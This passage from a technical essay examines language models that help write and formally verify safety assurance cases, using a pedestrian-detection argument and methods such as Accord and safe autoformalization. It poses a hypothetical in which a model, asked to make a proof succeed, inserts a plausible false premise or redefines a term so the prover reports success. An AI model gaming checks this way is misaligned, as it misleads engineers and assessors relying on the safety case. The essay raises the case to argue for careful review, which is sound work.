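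Four of the works tested models' knowledge of notation, for example by asking what elements a goal structure contains. The answers are in manuals available online. Six checked whether a model could reproduce human-written work. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and "completely identified more than half" of the human-written ones. But the examples in such tests came from papers older than the models' training data, so the models may have been repeating what they had read. The examples were also small, academic ones that lacked much of what real safety assurance requires.

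Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies have not shown that tools of this kind work, and that the tools remain "experimental". They see good reasons to think language models could make systems less safe or fail to save money. The difficult part of writing a safety argument is the thinking, and engineers may skip it if a model does the typing. Supervising a model is also a different task from writing an argument, and nobody knows how well people do it. They also suggest comparing models with cheaper aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters.

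In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, a talk based on work with Rushby, Bloomfield (2025) expects the burden of proof to shift. Engineers must now justify using AI in assurance, but they may later have to justify not using it. Accord's results weaken the doubt about costs, at least for proofs about software. They don't settle the doubt about supervision, because Accord relies on its reviewers' judgement and the evaluation didn't measure how many mismatches the reviewers missed.

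### A false premise that completes the proof

Supervision matters most when a proof fails and a model has to repair it. Suppose that the engineers give a model the pedestrian argument without E3, the claim that the labels cover the pedestrians, and ask it to make the proof of G1 succeed. The model could add one line:

$$\forall d:\ \mathrm{Label}(d) = \mathrm{GroundTruth}(d)$$

The prover can now replace the label in E2 with the pedestrian, which gives E5, and E1 extends this result to the ODD. The proof is shorter because it no longer needs the rule that covering is transitive. Every step is correct, and PVS would report G1 as proved.

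The new premise is much stronger than E3. It is false whenever a label differs from the pedestrian by even one pixel, so if the annotators deliberately drew every box slightly too large, E3 would be true but the new premise would be false for every image. It also covers images from the road, which nobody labels. But it looks harmless, and a busy reviewer who thinks of labels as "ground truth" might accept it as a convention.

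General tests for bad premises would not help much, because the equation is consistent with the other premises and the proof fails without it.

The model could also *define* GroundTruth as another name for Label. The file would then contain no false premise about labels, but G1 would be a claim about labels, even though the name GroundTruth suggests pedestrians. An assessor who read only the list of premises would not notice the change.

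Some methods automate this kind of repair. In *Safin-1.5* (2026), a solver identifies proof obligations it can't resolve because a relation between terms is missing. Proposed "semantic bridges" then fill the gaps, and a language model judges whether each bridge is reasonable, using a table that gives each symbol's meaning in English. This test makes sense for common knowledge, such as that every bicycle is a vehicle. "The labels match the pedestrians" also sounds reasonable, but a safety case needs evidence that someone has checked the labels.

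The solver also tries to prove the opposite of the conclusion and looks for the bridges that this would require. For the shuttle, one such bridge might be "in some images, the pedestrian's leg extends beyond the enlarged box". Seeing this next to the bridge for the original conclusion could help engineers working on a safety case realise that both sound plausible and that they need evidence to choose between them.

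Accord has stricter rules for repairs. A model that proposes a new condition must explain why callers should guarantee it and which intended uses it would exclude. If the failed proof exposes a real defect in the code, the model must report the defect instead of writing a contract that avoids it. Accord also audits the axioms before people review the result.

A fault in a cryptographic library shows why the excluded uses matter. One function stores a buffer of random data, and the contract generated for it required the caller to choose an algorithm first, although the function's proof didn't need this condition. A reviewer found that the code also let a program store an empty buffer and then choose an algorithm that needs 16 bytes. A later function would copy 16 bytes from the empty buffer and read memory outside it. The library's developers have since fixed the fault. If the reviewer had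 accepted the condition as a formality, the proof would still have been correct for callers who followed the contract, but the fault would have stayed in the code.

Asking the same question would reveal the problem with the equation about labels, which excludes every image in which the label doesn't match the pedestrian, including the one with a leg in deep shadow.

### Does the formula mean what the sentence means?

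The most developed check on translation comes from Amazon Web Services. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, start from the observation that a formula doesn't have to match a sentence exactly to be safe. It may err in one direction, and the direction depends on its role:

- A guarantee must be at least as strong as the sentence. Otherwise a system can satisfy the formula and violate the intended requirement.
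- An assumption must be no stronger than the sentence. Otherwise the proof relies on something that nobody promised.

The pedestrian argument contains both errors. The formula for the guarantee G1 is too weak because it leaves out pedestrians the network misses, and the formula for the assumption E1 is far stronger than "a faithful approximation".

To find a safe translation, Acar and Goldweber have a language model write several candidate formulas for a sentence. A solver then works out which candidates imply which others. For an assumption, the search starts with a weak candidate that the sentence clearly implies and moves towards stronger ones. At each step, a language model judges only whether the sentence guarantees what the stronger formula adds.

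Applied to "the labels cover the pedestrians", the search might go like this:

| Candidate formula | What it adds | Does the sentence guarantee this? |
|---|---|---|
| The label overlaps the pedestrian | (starting point) | Yes |
| The label contains the pedestrian | No part of the pedestrian is outside the label | Yes |
| The label equals the pedestrian's box | The label has no extra room | No |

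The search stops at "contains" (E3) and rejects the equation. When the goal is a guarantee, the search instead runs from strong candidates to weaker ones. Safety then depends on the model never wrongly answering "yes", since a wrong "no" only makes the result more cautious than necessary.

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on security properties of cloud services. Experts judged its choice safe in all 20 cases they reviewed. Choosing the most common meaning among the candidates was unsafe in 25% of cases, and having a model select the most consistent candidate was unsafe in 10%. They also asked the same model about each formula as a whole, without the step-by-step comparison. That approach was unsafe in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%, so the narrow questions seem to account for much of the benefit.

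Twenty cases is a small sample. By the calculation used earlier for error-free tests, a method that fails in 14% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 20. For another 152 statements, people inspected only the translations that a language model had flagged as suspicious. They confirmed that three were unsafe because they were too weak for their sentences, and there may be more among the translations that the model didn't flag. The sentences also concerned matters such as who may access a service, which engineers can define much more precisely than "pedestrian".

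In mathematics, where the source texts are precise, people still make the final check on a translation. *MathAdv* (2026), which introduces a collection of problems in Lean, states that current models can't ensure on their own that a translation is both valid Lean and faithful to the original. Its pipeline corrects the code until Lean accepts it, which shows only that the statement is well formed. The pipeline then compares the translation's meaning with the original's, and experts review the result.

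Even a perfect translation can leave a false premise in the proof. If a language model writes "every label exactly matches its pedestrian" in the safety case and then translates this as the equation, the formula matches the sentence and the translation would pass a check. The engineers would still have to audit the labels to find out that the premise is false.
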